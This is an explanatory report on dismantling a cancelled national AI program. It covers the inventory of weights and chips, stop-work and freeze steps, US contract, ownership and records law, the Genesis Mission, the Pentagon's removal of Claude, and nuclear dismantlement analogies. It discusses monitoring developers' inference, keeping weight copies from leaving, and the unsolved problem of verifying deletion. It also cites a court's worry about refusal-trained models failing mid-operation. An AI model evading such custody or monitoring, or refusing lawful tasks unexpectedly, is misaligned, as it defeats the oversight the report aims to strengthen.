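# Decommissioning the assets of a cancelled national AI program

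## What a cancelled AI program leaves behind

A national AI program is a state-directed effort to build advanced artificial intelligence, with its own or contracted models, computing clusters and staff. A government can end one with a budget vote or a signed order, but the capability remains because the trained models and chips still exist and the staff still know how to build another system.

Cancellation is the decision to end a program's mandate or funding. By itself, it leaves every asset in place. Decommissioning is the subsequent work of bringing each remaining asset to a chosen end state and checking that it got there. An end state is an asset's final condition, whether deleted, stored, transferred, reused or destroyed. If a ministry orders a deletion but never checks the disks, it has not decommissioned the data.

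A pause differs from a cancellation because the government means to resume. It keeps the staff on the payroll, maintains the chips and holds the latest copy of the model ready to continue from, so no asset reaches an end state. A change of owner is not a cancellation either, though it can look much like the end state "transferred". The program continues if its mandate moves with the assets. A cluster that a weather service takes over to run forecasts has reached an end state, but if a defence contractor takes over the cluster, the model and the team together, the program continues under a new owner.

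No government is known to have cancelled and dismantled a frontier-scale AI program. Planners have direct evidence about the parts, such as how large a model file is or how many chips it needs, but they have only analogies for dismantling a whole program, mostly from nuclear weapons and other closed state programs.

### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves and are enough to run it with modest software. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models (those whose developers publish the weights) at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

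Training begins with nearly random weights. The developer feeds the model text or other data, compares its predictions with the actual data, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A run that keeps 100,000 chips busy for three months would take a single chip 25,000 years, so developers split the work across a cluster. Runs also crash, so developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Barnett points out that frontier training also keeps many copies of the weights on different hardware. A program's copies are therefore spread across many places even before anyone tries to hide one.

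Inference means running the finished model, whose weights no longer change. The chips pass the user's input through the weights to produce each word or fragment of a word, and the main requirement is enough memory to hold the weights. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have roughly 200 to 300 gigabytes of memory each, so about half a dozen can hold a terabyte. Barnett contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) needed to train a frontier model with the single cluster of only a few needed to run it. Serving millions of users takes far more chips, but a small group with one purpose may need only one copy of the model.

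Closing the training cluster does not disable the trained model. If the cluster is kept, its chips can switch from training the model to running it (inference). At eight chips per copy, a cluster of 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies at once. Barnett cautions that the sharp distinction between training and inference reflects how AI is currently built and could blur.

### The inventory

Besides weights and checkpoints, a program leaves its training data and training code. The code includes the software that prepares data, divides a run among thousands of chips and recovers from failures, along with the settings that worked. The program also leaves saved outputs and test records, which are easy to overlook. A large store of a model's answers can be used to train another model, and a record of a dangerous-capability test may contain detailed dangerous information. The program also leaves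 chips, buildings with their cooling and power contracts, and staff with tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and that written records do not fully capture.

Most entries in the table are judgements based on the nature of each asset. The entries on the size of the weights, the concentration of chips and the small number of top researchers are firmer and rest on Barnett's paper.

| Asset | Ease of copying | Speed of losing value | Cost of replacement | Ease of detection by outsiders |
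|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Very easy; about 1 TB for a top open model | Fast commercially; a dangerous ability does not fade | A full training run at first, then less each year | Very hard |
| Training code | Very easy | Fast, as methods improve | Moderate if the staff remain, high if they have gone | Very hard |
| Training data | Easy, though bulky | Slow | Low for public text, very high for unique experiments or secret records | Hard |
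| Saved outputs and test records | Very easy | Slow | High once the model is gone | Very hard |
| Chips | Only a few factories can make them | Fast, as new generations arrive | High | Fairly easy in large data centres, hard when scattered |
| Buildings and power contracts | Not copyable | Slow | High, with long construction times | Easy |
| Staff | Not copyable, though people can teach | Gradual, as skills go stale | High; few people work at the frontier | Moderate; colleagues notice when experts vanish |

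The loss of value is easiest to quantify for the weights. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needed 100,000 chips for its training run, then two years later a competitor could match it in the same time with about 11,000 chips at the slow rate, or 28 at the fast rate. This range is too wide to predict much about any particular model, but even at the slow rate, old weights become much easier to replace, and a government would need less time to rebuild. Losing value doesn't make the weights less dangerous, because a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon today will still be able to in five years.

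The assets that are easiest to copy are also the hardest to detect, which makes it difficult to prove that a program is over. The vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres, and Barnett lists satellite imagery, analysis of power infrastructure and supply-chain records as ways to check on them from outside. A one-terabyte file of model weights leaves no such trace. If a government publicly demolished a data centre, its rivals would still not know whether the weights had been deleted, and Barnett calls verifying that deletion an unsolved problem.

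A cancelled program also leaves behind its staff. Barnett argues that so few researchers can meaningfully advance frontier AI that a state would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret program without somebody noticing. That check weakens if AI systems take over the research.

### How the reason for cancelling changes the end state

If a government cancels a program because tests show that its model can do most of the work of AI research on its own, the weights are the main problem. Barnett counts such a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it could do no great harm directly, because it could help produce a successor that would. He thinks creating the model should be enough to trigger monitoring of the developer's inference and continued surveillance to keep copies from leaving. The sensible options are to delete every copy of the weights or to place them in custody, meaning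 restricted storage where no single person or body can use them alone. They should not be given to a university. The chips also need monitoring, since a few of them are enough to run a copy that the deletion team missed.

When a state cancels its program under an international agreement, the chips and what other states can verify become the main concerns. Barnett outlines a regime in which states prohibit training above a set amount of computing and gather all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, but continue to run existing models that are not dangerous. A state that cancelled its program to join such a treaty could keep using its present model in hospitals and tax offices while it moved 50,000 chips to a monitored site. The natural outcome is to reuse the chips under supervision. If the parties do not trust the monitoring, the last resort is to power off or disconnect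 the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which gives up all the work the chips could have done.

A government has the most freedom over what to do with the assets when it cancels a program because of cost. For example, a finance ministry might no longer be able to justify the electricity bill for a harmless model that reads satellite images of crops. It has good reason to recover what it can by leasing out the chips, giving the weights to an agricultural institute and selling the power contract. Destroying any of these would waste money without improving safety. Before transferring the weights, the ministry still has to check whether they could reveal confidential data. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so weights trained on confidential farm returns could expose those returns outside the ministry.

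Officials are most likely to be careless with a program's assets when the program failed technically. Suppose an army spends two years on a translation model that turns out worse than one it could have bought. The test records are now worth more than the weights, because the next team can learn from them what did not work, and the chips and staff can go to other projects. Leaving the weights on a shared server as scrap is still risky. Barnett notes that developers can raise a model's capabilities by letting it run longer on each problem, and that people can modify a model after training, so a disappointing model may improve with later software. Deleting the weights properly takes little effort, and officials could instead keep a copy in a locked archive if researchers want to study the failure.

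Real cancellations will probably have several of these motives, and the announced reason may not be the main one. A program that a parliament cuts to save money may also hold a model that failed a safety test. It seems safest to choose each asset's end state separately, based on the most serious concern about that asset.

### The US Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the US government's effort to speed up science with AI, shows what a national program owns and what it borrows. It is a year old and growing. The Department of Energy leads it, and *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the program aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. It is much more loosely organized than a single laboratory building one frontier model. The founding executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes a shared platform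 of national-laboratory supercomputers, secure cloud computing, scientific datasets, AI agents, tools for automated experiments, and foundation models (large models that others can adapt) for particular sciences.

The program launched without a defined budget. In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House committee that $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money pays for research awards, datasets and facilities. By October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reported a first-year total of 297 projects, with $159 million for the 12 newest large ones. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the program, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research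 funds to it.

The government most clearly owns the laboratories, the federal datasets and some of the machines. Lux, the first Genesis supercomputer, went live in November 2026 (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). It ranks 14th on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers and is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the chipmaker AMD and the Department of Energy (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Larger machines are planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago: Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice, with 100,000. Even there ownership is mixed, since the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes "shared investments and shared computing power" between government and industry. Solstice would have about a fourteenth as many GPUs as one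 private developer, SpaceXAI, which is approaching 1.44 million and building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to run them (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*).

The borrowed part of the program is large. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven companies have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Microsoft's pledge, for example, consists of $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). A credit is a right to use somebody else's machine or model. When it runs out, the government has nothing to shut down, and the company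 still has the model. Whatever researchers trained or stored on the company's cloud also stays there until somebody removes it.

Most of the organisations involved are also outside the government. By Burt's count, the consortium around the program has more than 340 members, including 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories. The University of California San Diego leads a project to expand a database of RNA structures five-fold for training models, and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems leads one to build a digital simulation of a fusion device. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the department is also training new people, with $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship. Some of the knowledge will go abroad. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*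 (2026) describes a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan.

The executive order sets no end date or procedure for winding the program down, and it makes the program subject to funding from Congress. Gil told Axios in June 2026 that for the work to last, Congress would have to put more money into research and pass a law codifying the mission. The order does direct the Secretary of Energy to set clear policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, and to draft standard agreements for sharing models. In any program built like this one, those policies and agreements would determine who may delete a model that a university trained on a company's chips with federal data.

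## Taking control of the assets and removing the model from use

When a government cancels an AI program, officials first have to keep the assets as they are while they find out what exists and who owns it, because nobody has yet decided which weights to delete or which chips to sell. They stop the work, freeze existing copies of the model, make an inventory, settle ownership, and then take the model out of the systems that use it. The order matters because a contractor who hears of the cancellation before the freeze has time to copy the weights, and an agency that switches off a model before making an inventory will not know which of its systems have stopped working.

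US law has a standard tool for most of these steps. The drafters mostly had machinery and paper in mind, so the tools work well for chips and buildings but poorly for model weights.

### Stopping the work and freezing the copies

A stop-work order is a written instruction from the government's contracting officer to halt work on a contract. Under a standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, the contractor must stop for up to 90 days and keep its costs down. Before the 90 days run out, the officer must terminate the contract, agree an extension with the contractor or let the work resume. If the work resumes, the government may owe money for the delay. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks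 after US nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to the AI company Anthropic in early March 2026. The president had just told every agency to stop using the company's model, Claude.

A stop-work order halts a training run, but it does not prevent an engineer from copying the last checkpoint to another server. Officials need a separate freeze on both copying and deletion. Deletion is easier to forget because training software often deletes old checkpoints automatically to save space. A cloud provider may also erase an account some weeks after payments stop, so an agency that stops paying on the first day could lose its only evidence of what the program built.

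No published freeze procedure for a frontier AI program seems to exist, but administrators could take most of the steps from ordinary security practice. They would turn off automatic deletion and replication, block large transfers out of the storage network and replace any keys that individual engineers hold. They would also save the access logs from the weeks before the announcement, since somebody who expected the cancellation would have made a copy then. A few engineers should keep their access, under supervision, because they may be the only people who know where everything is.

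The next step is to inventory the program's assets. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission*, part of the Australian government's standard for AI systems, is a useful starting point because it covers the whole production system rather than a single model or dataset. Agencies must plan, carry out and document the retirement, shutdown or repurposing of each component. The standard also refers them to guidance on assessing the consequences of a shutdown, involving the people it affects and keeping detailed records. It lists unauthorised access and data breaches as the risks to control. This is about enough for a chatbot on a tax website, but a program whose weights a foreign intelligence service would want to steal needs much more protection.

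An inventory also has to list whatever depends on the model. The US Department of Health and Human Services was already disabling Claude when it told employees on 2 March 2026 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Some dependencies are outside the agency, since defence contractors sell the government products that contain Claude and others that they built with its help. Products that call the model will fail when it is removed, but software that it only helped to write will keep working and can probably stay. Someone has to decide what must be removed and what can stay before the contractors start searching.

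### Ending the contract

Most US government contracts allow the government to end them even if the contractor has done nothing wrong, which is called termination for convenience. The government then pays only for the work done, a reasonable profit on that work and the cost of winding down, including settlements with subcontractors. It doesn't owe the profit the contractor expected on the remaining work, as a private buyer usually would. For example, a company that has spent $60 million on a $200 million training contract when the notice arrives, and must pay $8 million to get out of its chip leases, can claim $68 million plus some profit on the finished work. A contractor can challenge the termination in court, but it generally has to show bad faith or an abuse of discretion, and it seldom wins.

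After the notice, the standard clause requires the contractor to stop work, cancel its subcontracts and protect any property in which the government has an interest. The contractor must also hand over finished and unfinished work that it would have owed under the contract. It has 120 days to list the leftover property and a year to submit its final bill.

These duties are weaker when an agency has bought a commercial product. Under the commercial clause, the contractor is paid a share of the price for the work done, plus reasonable charges, and the clause expressly gives the government no right to audit the contractor's records. The clause is about payment, but an agency that cannot inspect a company's accounts is poorly placed to demand a search of its servers. More AI contracts are likely to take this form. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the audit office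 of the US Congress, describes recent changes that generally require agencies to buy commercial products and services when possible. GAO also found agencies using agreements outside the purchasing rules, which have only the exit terms the parties wrote themselves. The purchasing rules are being rewritten, so the details of all these clauses may change.

The rules for property held by contractors work well for hardware. The government keeps title to equipment it lent, and under a contract that reimburses the contractor's costs, it generally takes title to equipment the contractor bought and charged to the contract. Officials offer equipment the government no longer needs to other federal agencies before donating or selling it. Universities that buy equipment with a federal grant usually hold title to it, with conditions. But the purchasing rules exclude intellectual property and software from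 their definition of government property, so the government may own the chips in a company's data centre but not the model weights stored there.

### Who owns weights trained with public money

GAO explains that the government's rights in a contractor's intellectual property can depend on how the contractor developed it and who paid. The Pentagon's standard clauses give the government unlimited rights in software that it funded entirely. If both sides paid, the government can use the software for government purposes, and its rights usually become unlimited after five years. If the contractor paid for everything, the government's rights are narrow. For commercial software, the government has whatever rights the vendor's licence allows.

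In all of these cases, the contractor normally remains the owner and the government holds a licence to use and copy the asset. That is enough for an agency that wants to keep a model running after a company loses interest in it, but it does not give a government decommissioning a program the power to make the company delete its own copy of the weights.

It is also unclear how the clauses apply to weights. The rules define software mainly as instructions and treat computer databases separately, and a file of a trillion numbers is arguably closer to a database. How the weights are classified could change which rights the government gets.

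The hardest case is a company's model that an agency has paid to adapt. Say a company spends $1 billion of its own money on a model, and a health agency then pays $20 million to train it further on patients' records. If that training adjusts all the weights, the result is a single file from which nobody can separate the publicly funded part. Engineers can avoid this by storing the adjustments in a small separate file called an adapter, which the agency can later delete without changing the company's original model. Requiring an adapter in the original contract adds little cost, but it is impossible to arrange one on the day of cancellation.

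The last column of the table is a reading of the general rules, since there is little case law on weights.

| Arrangement | Who normally holds the weights | What the agency can do on cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Agency staff train a model on government machines | The agency | Delete, store or transfer them, subject to records law |
| A company trains a new model entirely with public money | The company, and the agency if the contract required delivery | Use or delete its own copy; order the company to delete only if the contract allows it |
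| A company adapts its own model with public money | The company, sometimes with a copy on government systems | Delete its own copy and any separate adapter |
| An agency buys access as a service | The company | Stop using and paying; recover its data as the contract provides |

Without a deletion clause, a government that wants a company's model weights deleted has to negotiate, buy them or pass a law. Forcing deletion would probably also lead to a claim for compensation, because the US Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property. Writing the clause early is much cheaper, and the Genesis Mission's standard agreements for sharing models would be a natural place for it.

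Agencies are not yet learning much from each other about contract terms on data rights. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, and found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from them. GAO gave data rights terms as one example of what the agencies were failing to share.

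### Duties to keep and duties to destroy

An agency that owns its weights may still not be free to delete them. Under the Federal Records Act, officials can destroy a federal record only under a schedule that the head of the National Archives has approved, and wilful unlawful destruction is a crime. The Act covers recorded information in any form that an agency makes or receives in its public business and that is worth preserving as evidence of its activities or for the information it contains. The program's test reports, design decisions and emails clearly qualify, and so can files that a contractor holds under the government's control. It is less clear whether weights qualify, because they are recorded information but contain little that a historian could read. A program manager would be wise to ask the Archives before deleting them.

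A party that can reasonably expect litigation has a separate duty to preserve relevant evidence, and lawyers call the instruction to do so a litigation hold. If the party destroys electronic evidence on purpose, a judge can tell the jury to assume the lost material was unfavourable, or decide the case against that party. Cancelled programs attract lawsuits, and contractors have six years to bring a claim over a federal contract. Writers may also sue over books in the training data. The duty to preserve evidence can override a promise to delete data. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have erased, because newspapers suing the company for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence.

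Weights trained on secret documents can memorise them, so the cautious course is to classify the weights at the same level as the documents. A contractor generally has to return or destroy classified material after its contract ends, unless the agency lets it keep some. Records law still applies to classified material. An agency can order a contractor to destroy its copies, but needs approval to destroy the last copy if it is a federal record.

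A regulator or court can also order a model destroyed. Algorithmic disgorgement requires a company to delete models it built with unlawfully obtained data, so that it does not keep what it gained by breaking the law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used this remedy in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo app maker that had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The company had 90 days to delete the models and algorithms built with those photos, and it had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over data its Kurbo app had collected from children.

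The FTC therefore relied mostly on legal means to check compliance. The companies also had to file compliance reports, keep records and answer the commission's questions, and they faced fines for breaking the orders. Neither order required an outside expert to search the company's storage for leftover copies. A sworn statement is decent evidence when the signatory fears prosecution and the model is worth less than the penalty, but it would do little to reassure a rival state about a frontier model, which could be worth far more than any fine.

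Full deletion is also the bluntest remedy. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) argues that the remedy should match the harm, and describes a range from deleting the whole model to "machine unlearning", which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Exact unlearning methods can require a lot of computing, and the methods that require less are less precise. The paper also cites experiments in which attackers inferred or reconstructed data that a model had supposedly forgotten. An agency might accept that risk for a few names in a benefits database, but it should delete the weights if the data were weapon designs.

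When an agency is required both to preserve a model and to destroy it, the practical solution is usually to keep one sealed copy and delete the rest. The agency can then ask the judge or the Archives for permission to delete the last copy. Many disputes will depend on the training data or the test records, so a court may allow the agency to delete the weights if those are preserved. A safety official who wants a dangerous model deleted within a week may have to guard it for years while waiting for permission.

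### Paying for the wind-down

The Superconducting Super Collider gives a sense of what this work costs. It was to be the world's largest particle accelerator, in an 87-kilometre underground ring south of Dallas. By the time Congress cancelled it in October 1993, the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had bored some 23 kilometres of tunnel. Congress redirected the $640 million set aside for the project in that year's budget bill to an orderly termination, a sum equal to almost a third of what had already been spent.

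The laboratory had about 2,000 staff, who needed severance pay and help finding work. The Department of Energy had to settle contractors' claims, find new owners for the equipment and make the shafts safe. It also had to settle with Texas, which had contributed hundreds of millions of dollars. Finding a use for the site took longest. A chemical company bought the main buildings in 2012, almost two decades after the vote.

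An AI program has no tunnel to fill, so its final bill may be a much smaller share of its budget, but the claims, staff and property would be similar. A half-dug tunnel can be left unfunded for a year, but a gap in funding is more dangerous for an AI program because the model weights need guards and a working security system from the first night. A contractor whose payments have stopped has little reason to provide either. A cancellation law should therefore include money for the wind-down, as the 1993 law did.

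### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The removal of Anthropic's Claude from US government use is the most recent and best-documented case of a government withdrawing a frontier model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to spread AI across the Pentagon. The two sides then fell out because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

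On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) links the delay to Anthropic being one of the few AI companies cleared for classified work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier it considers a sabotage threat. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, but chose the rarely used supply chain designation instead.

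Civilian agencies moved fast because most only had to block access. The Office of Personnel Management cut off Claude at once, the Department of Homeland Security prepared firewall blocks, and the Treasury had removed the models from its systems by the end of the following week. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the military 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and extended the ban to contractors.

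The military was still using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off them. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for helping the military sort and analyse intelligence.

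In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that exchanging one model for another was simple. The surrounding work was slower, because staff had to disconnect each integration separately and the replacement had to pass security reviews before it could enter a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a network takes months. She also worried that users who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would look for the wrong ones in its replacement. The same problem would arise whenever staff switch to another model, including when the old one is removed for safety reasons.

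Anthropic could not have switched Claude off for the Pentagon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company only supplied the model and could not "access, alter, or shut down" it after deployment. The company also could not see the military's prompts. This arrangement is good security for a classified network, but it leaves removal entirely to the customer, and the vendor cannot confirm that the customer has deleted every copy.

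The deadlines for removing Anthropic's products slipped. In July, TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) relayed a report by the trade publication Breaking Defense on an Air Force Research Laboratory notice telling contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September. TechNews called this earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline, but 180 days from 5 March also end on 1 September, so the department may already have been working to a later date. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, said about 90% of the work had moved to other vendors and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven had moved "months ago".

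On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. According to *미 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of that report, the department had planned to finish by the end of August but overran because Claude was built into several systems. 정 names Maven among the places where the military had used Claude. If Michael was right about Maven, less prominent systems caused the final delay. His figures come from the department itself, and no outside check on them is public.

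Two courts disagreed about the legality of the designations while the work went on. On 27 August, exactly six months after the first orders, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. It struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one of the two designations. The judge, Rita Lin, accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Hegseth had made the other designation under a second law, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. This concern can remain despite the finding that Anthropic had no remote switch, since a model trained to refuse certain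 tasks could fail without any action by its maker. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

In this case, a well-funded department with replacement models available needed a little over seven months to remove a model from working systems, which is good evidence of how long removal takes. An agency with no replacement would also lose the work the model did, and its staff might press harder for delay. One official told Vincent they could do as much in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems.

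The Pentagon's removal of Claude is much weaker evidence about ending a program. Anthropic kept its weights, chips and staff, and continued to develop new models. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy the company's newer model, Mythos, according to news reports that the court cited. Nobody ordered Anthropic to destroy a model, so erasing every copy of Claude on military networks would still have left the original intact. Michael described the progress in terms of workloads moved to other vendors, which does not show whether anyone erased the old copies.

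## How nuclear weapons programs were dismantled

Nuclear disarmament is the best-documented case of states giving up dangerous technology. The United States has dismantled more than 12,000 warheads since 1994 but kept its weapons program. South Africa closed its program and destroyed its weapons, but it still has much of the uranium. Ukraine handed the warheads on its territory to Russia.

A country's ability to build nuclear weapons again after dismantling them depended mostly on whether it still had the fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium whose atoms split in a chain reaction to cause the explosion. Reactors make plutonium, and enrichment plants raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90% for most uranium weapons. Both processes need large plants and years of work. Even a country with a good design can't build a bomb without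 fissile material, and if it takes its bombs apart but keeps the material, it has already done the slowest part of building new ones.

### Taking US warheads apart

The US military retires a warhead before it is dismantled. The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) defines a retired warhead as one that has been removed from its missile or aircraft, no longer works and does not count towards the stockpile. It counts a warhead as dismantled only once it has been taken apart, which can be years later. The country's largest collection of nuclear weapons is in an underground complex at Kirtland Air Force Base, near Albuquerque, New Mexico. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, a survey of the arsenal, reports that most of the weapons there are retired and waiting to be dismantled.

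NNSA's *Dismantlement and Disposition* explains that the design laboratories and production plants identify the hazards of taking apart each type of weapon before work on it starts. Guarded trucks then carry the warheads to the Pantex plant near Amarillo, Texas. Technicians there separate the high explosive from the pit, the plutonium core that the explosive would compress to start the chain reaction. They do the most dangerous work in reinforced rooms with gravel roofs that would collapse and smother an accidental blast. Uranium parts go to a plant in Tennessee, but the pits stay at Pantex in sealed containers. *Trump Accelerates New Nuclear Warhead Production* (2026), by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that campaigns against new weapons, puts the number stored there at 15,000 or more.

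Official figures show 12,088 warheads dismantled between fiscal years 1994 and 2023. Pantex did almost half of that work in the first five years, averaging more than 1,000 warheads a year. It dismantled 354 in 2017, 122 in 2022 and only 69 in 2023, the latest year reported. About 2,000 retired warheads were still waiting to be dismantled, which would take about 29 years at the 2023 rate.

Before the slowdown, NNSA's *Dismantlement Fact Sheet* (2013) reported that work was ahead of schedule and that every weapon retired by 2009 would be dismantled by 2022. Some of the 2,000 may have been retired after 2009, so the figures don't prove that NNSA missed its goal. But the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* notes that the queue had shrunk by only about 500 since 2015, and concludes that dismantlement has become a lower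 priority. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) also think the number of warheads dismantled each year is falling. They expect that new warheads may soon enter the world's stockpiles faster than the United States and Russia dismantle old ones.

Outsiders have trouble counting the warheads awaiting dismantlement. The Federation of American Scientists had estimated 1,336 before the government published its figure of about 2,000. The Washington Times (2026) reports a SIPRI estimate of about 1,300 for this year. For both the official figure and the new estimate to be right, Pantex would have had to dismantle some 300 warheads a year since 2023, more than four times its last reported rate, so the estimate is probably too low. If so, specialists who study this arsenal full-time are wrong by several hundred warheads.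 The dismantlement totals also come from the US government, and no foreign inspectors have verified them, although physicists have designed ways to authenticate a warhead without revealing its secrets.

Dismantlement also supplies parts and materials to the remaining weapons program. In the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the dismantlement office's first task is to "recover critical components and materials to support existing weapon programs" and naval reactors. In the same budget request, the department seeks the capacity to make 80 new pits a year as close to 2030 as possible. Similarly, an AI laboratory might retire a model but keep its checkpoints and training data for the successor. Reusing the parts may be sensible, but it should not count as disarmament.

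### Thirty years of surplus plutonium

In the 1990s the United States declared about 50 tonnes of plutonium surplus to its military needs, according to S&P Global. The United States and Russia each committed to dispose of 34 tonnes under an agreement that took effect in 2011.

The United States planned at the time to burn the plutonium in power reactors. A plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina would blend plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make mixed-oxide fuel. The reactors would consume some of the plutonium, change the mix of isotopes in the rest and leave it inside spent fuel too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding. Construction of the plant began in 2007, and its expected cost then rose several-fold. The Department of Energy cancelled the unfinished plant in 2018, after spending roughly $6 billion on it.

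The replacement was called dilute and dispose. Workers would turn the plutonium into oxide powder, mix it with a material that makes it hard to extract, pack the mixture in drums and bury them in a salt bed in New Mexico. The New York Times' *U.S. Seeks to Give Weapons Grade Plutonium to Start Ups for Fuel* (2026) gives an estimated cost of $20 billion for 34 tonnes. Latitude Media's *DOE advances talks to fuel advanced nuclear reactors with old plutonium* cites a government watchdog's 2019 estimate of about $19 billion over three decades.

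Dilution leaves the isotopes unchanged, so a government that dug up the drums and chemically separated the plutonium would have weapons material again. Russia wanted both countries to use their plutonium as reactor fuel. The Obama administration was already planning to switch to burial when President Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, and Russia formally left it in October 2025.

The United States changed course again in May 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to halt its dilute-and-dispose program for surplus plutonium, except for its legal obligations to South Carolina. The state had sued because the plutonium sent there for the mixed-oxide plant had never left, and in 2020 it won a $600 million settlement and a promise that the department would remove 9.5 tonnes by 2037. Nuclear Watch New Mexico warns that the South Carolina site has only one glovebox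 (a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling plutonium) left for this work, so the dispute could resume.

The government now hopes companies will turn the plutonium into fuel for new kinds of reactor. The Department of Energy (2026) began negotiating with five companies on 27 May 2026, and those it selects must pay to build, run and decommission the processing plants. The department is offering 4.4 tonnes of metal and 15.3 tonnes of oxide, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE selects five companies to negotiate receipt of surplus U.S. plutonium*.

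Three Democratic members of Congress oppose the plan in a letter described by Clarke (2026) in *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer*. They fear that terrorists or hostile states could get hold of the plutonium, and they object that the United States would be doing at home what it discourages other countries from doing. Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz has warned that such fuels could encourage countries without nuclear weapons to develop technology they could use to make them. The plan also faces a practical obstacle because the United States has no mixed-oxide reactors, as Kovac (2026) notes in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*. Campaigners sent the department a legal demand on 8 September for a public environmental review, according to their announcement in nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National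 Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026).

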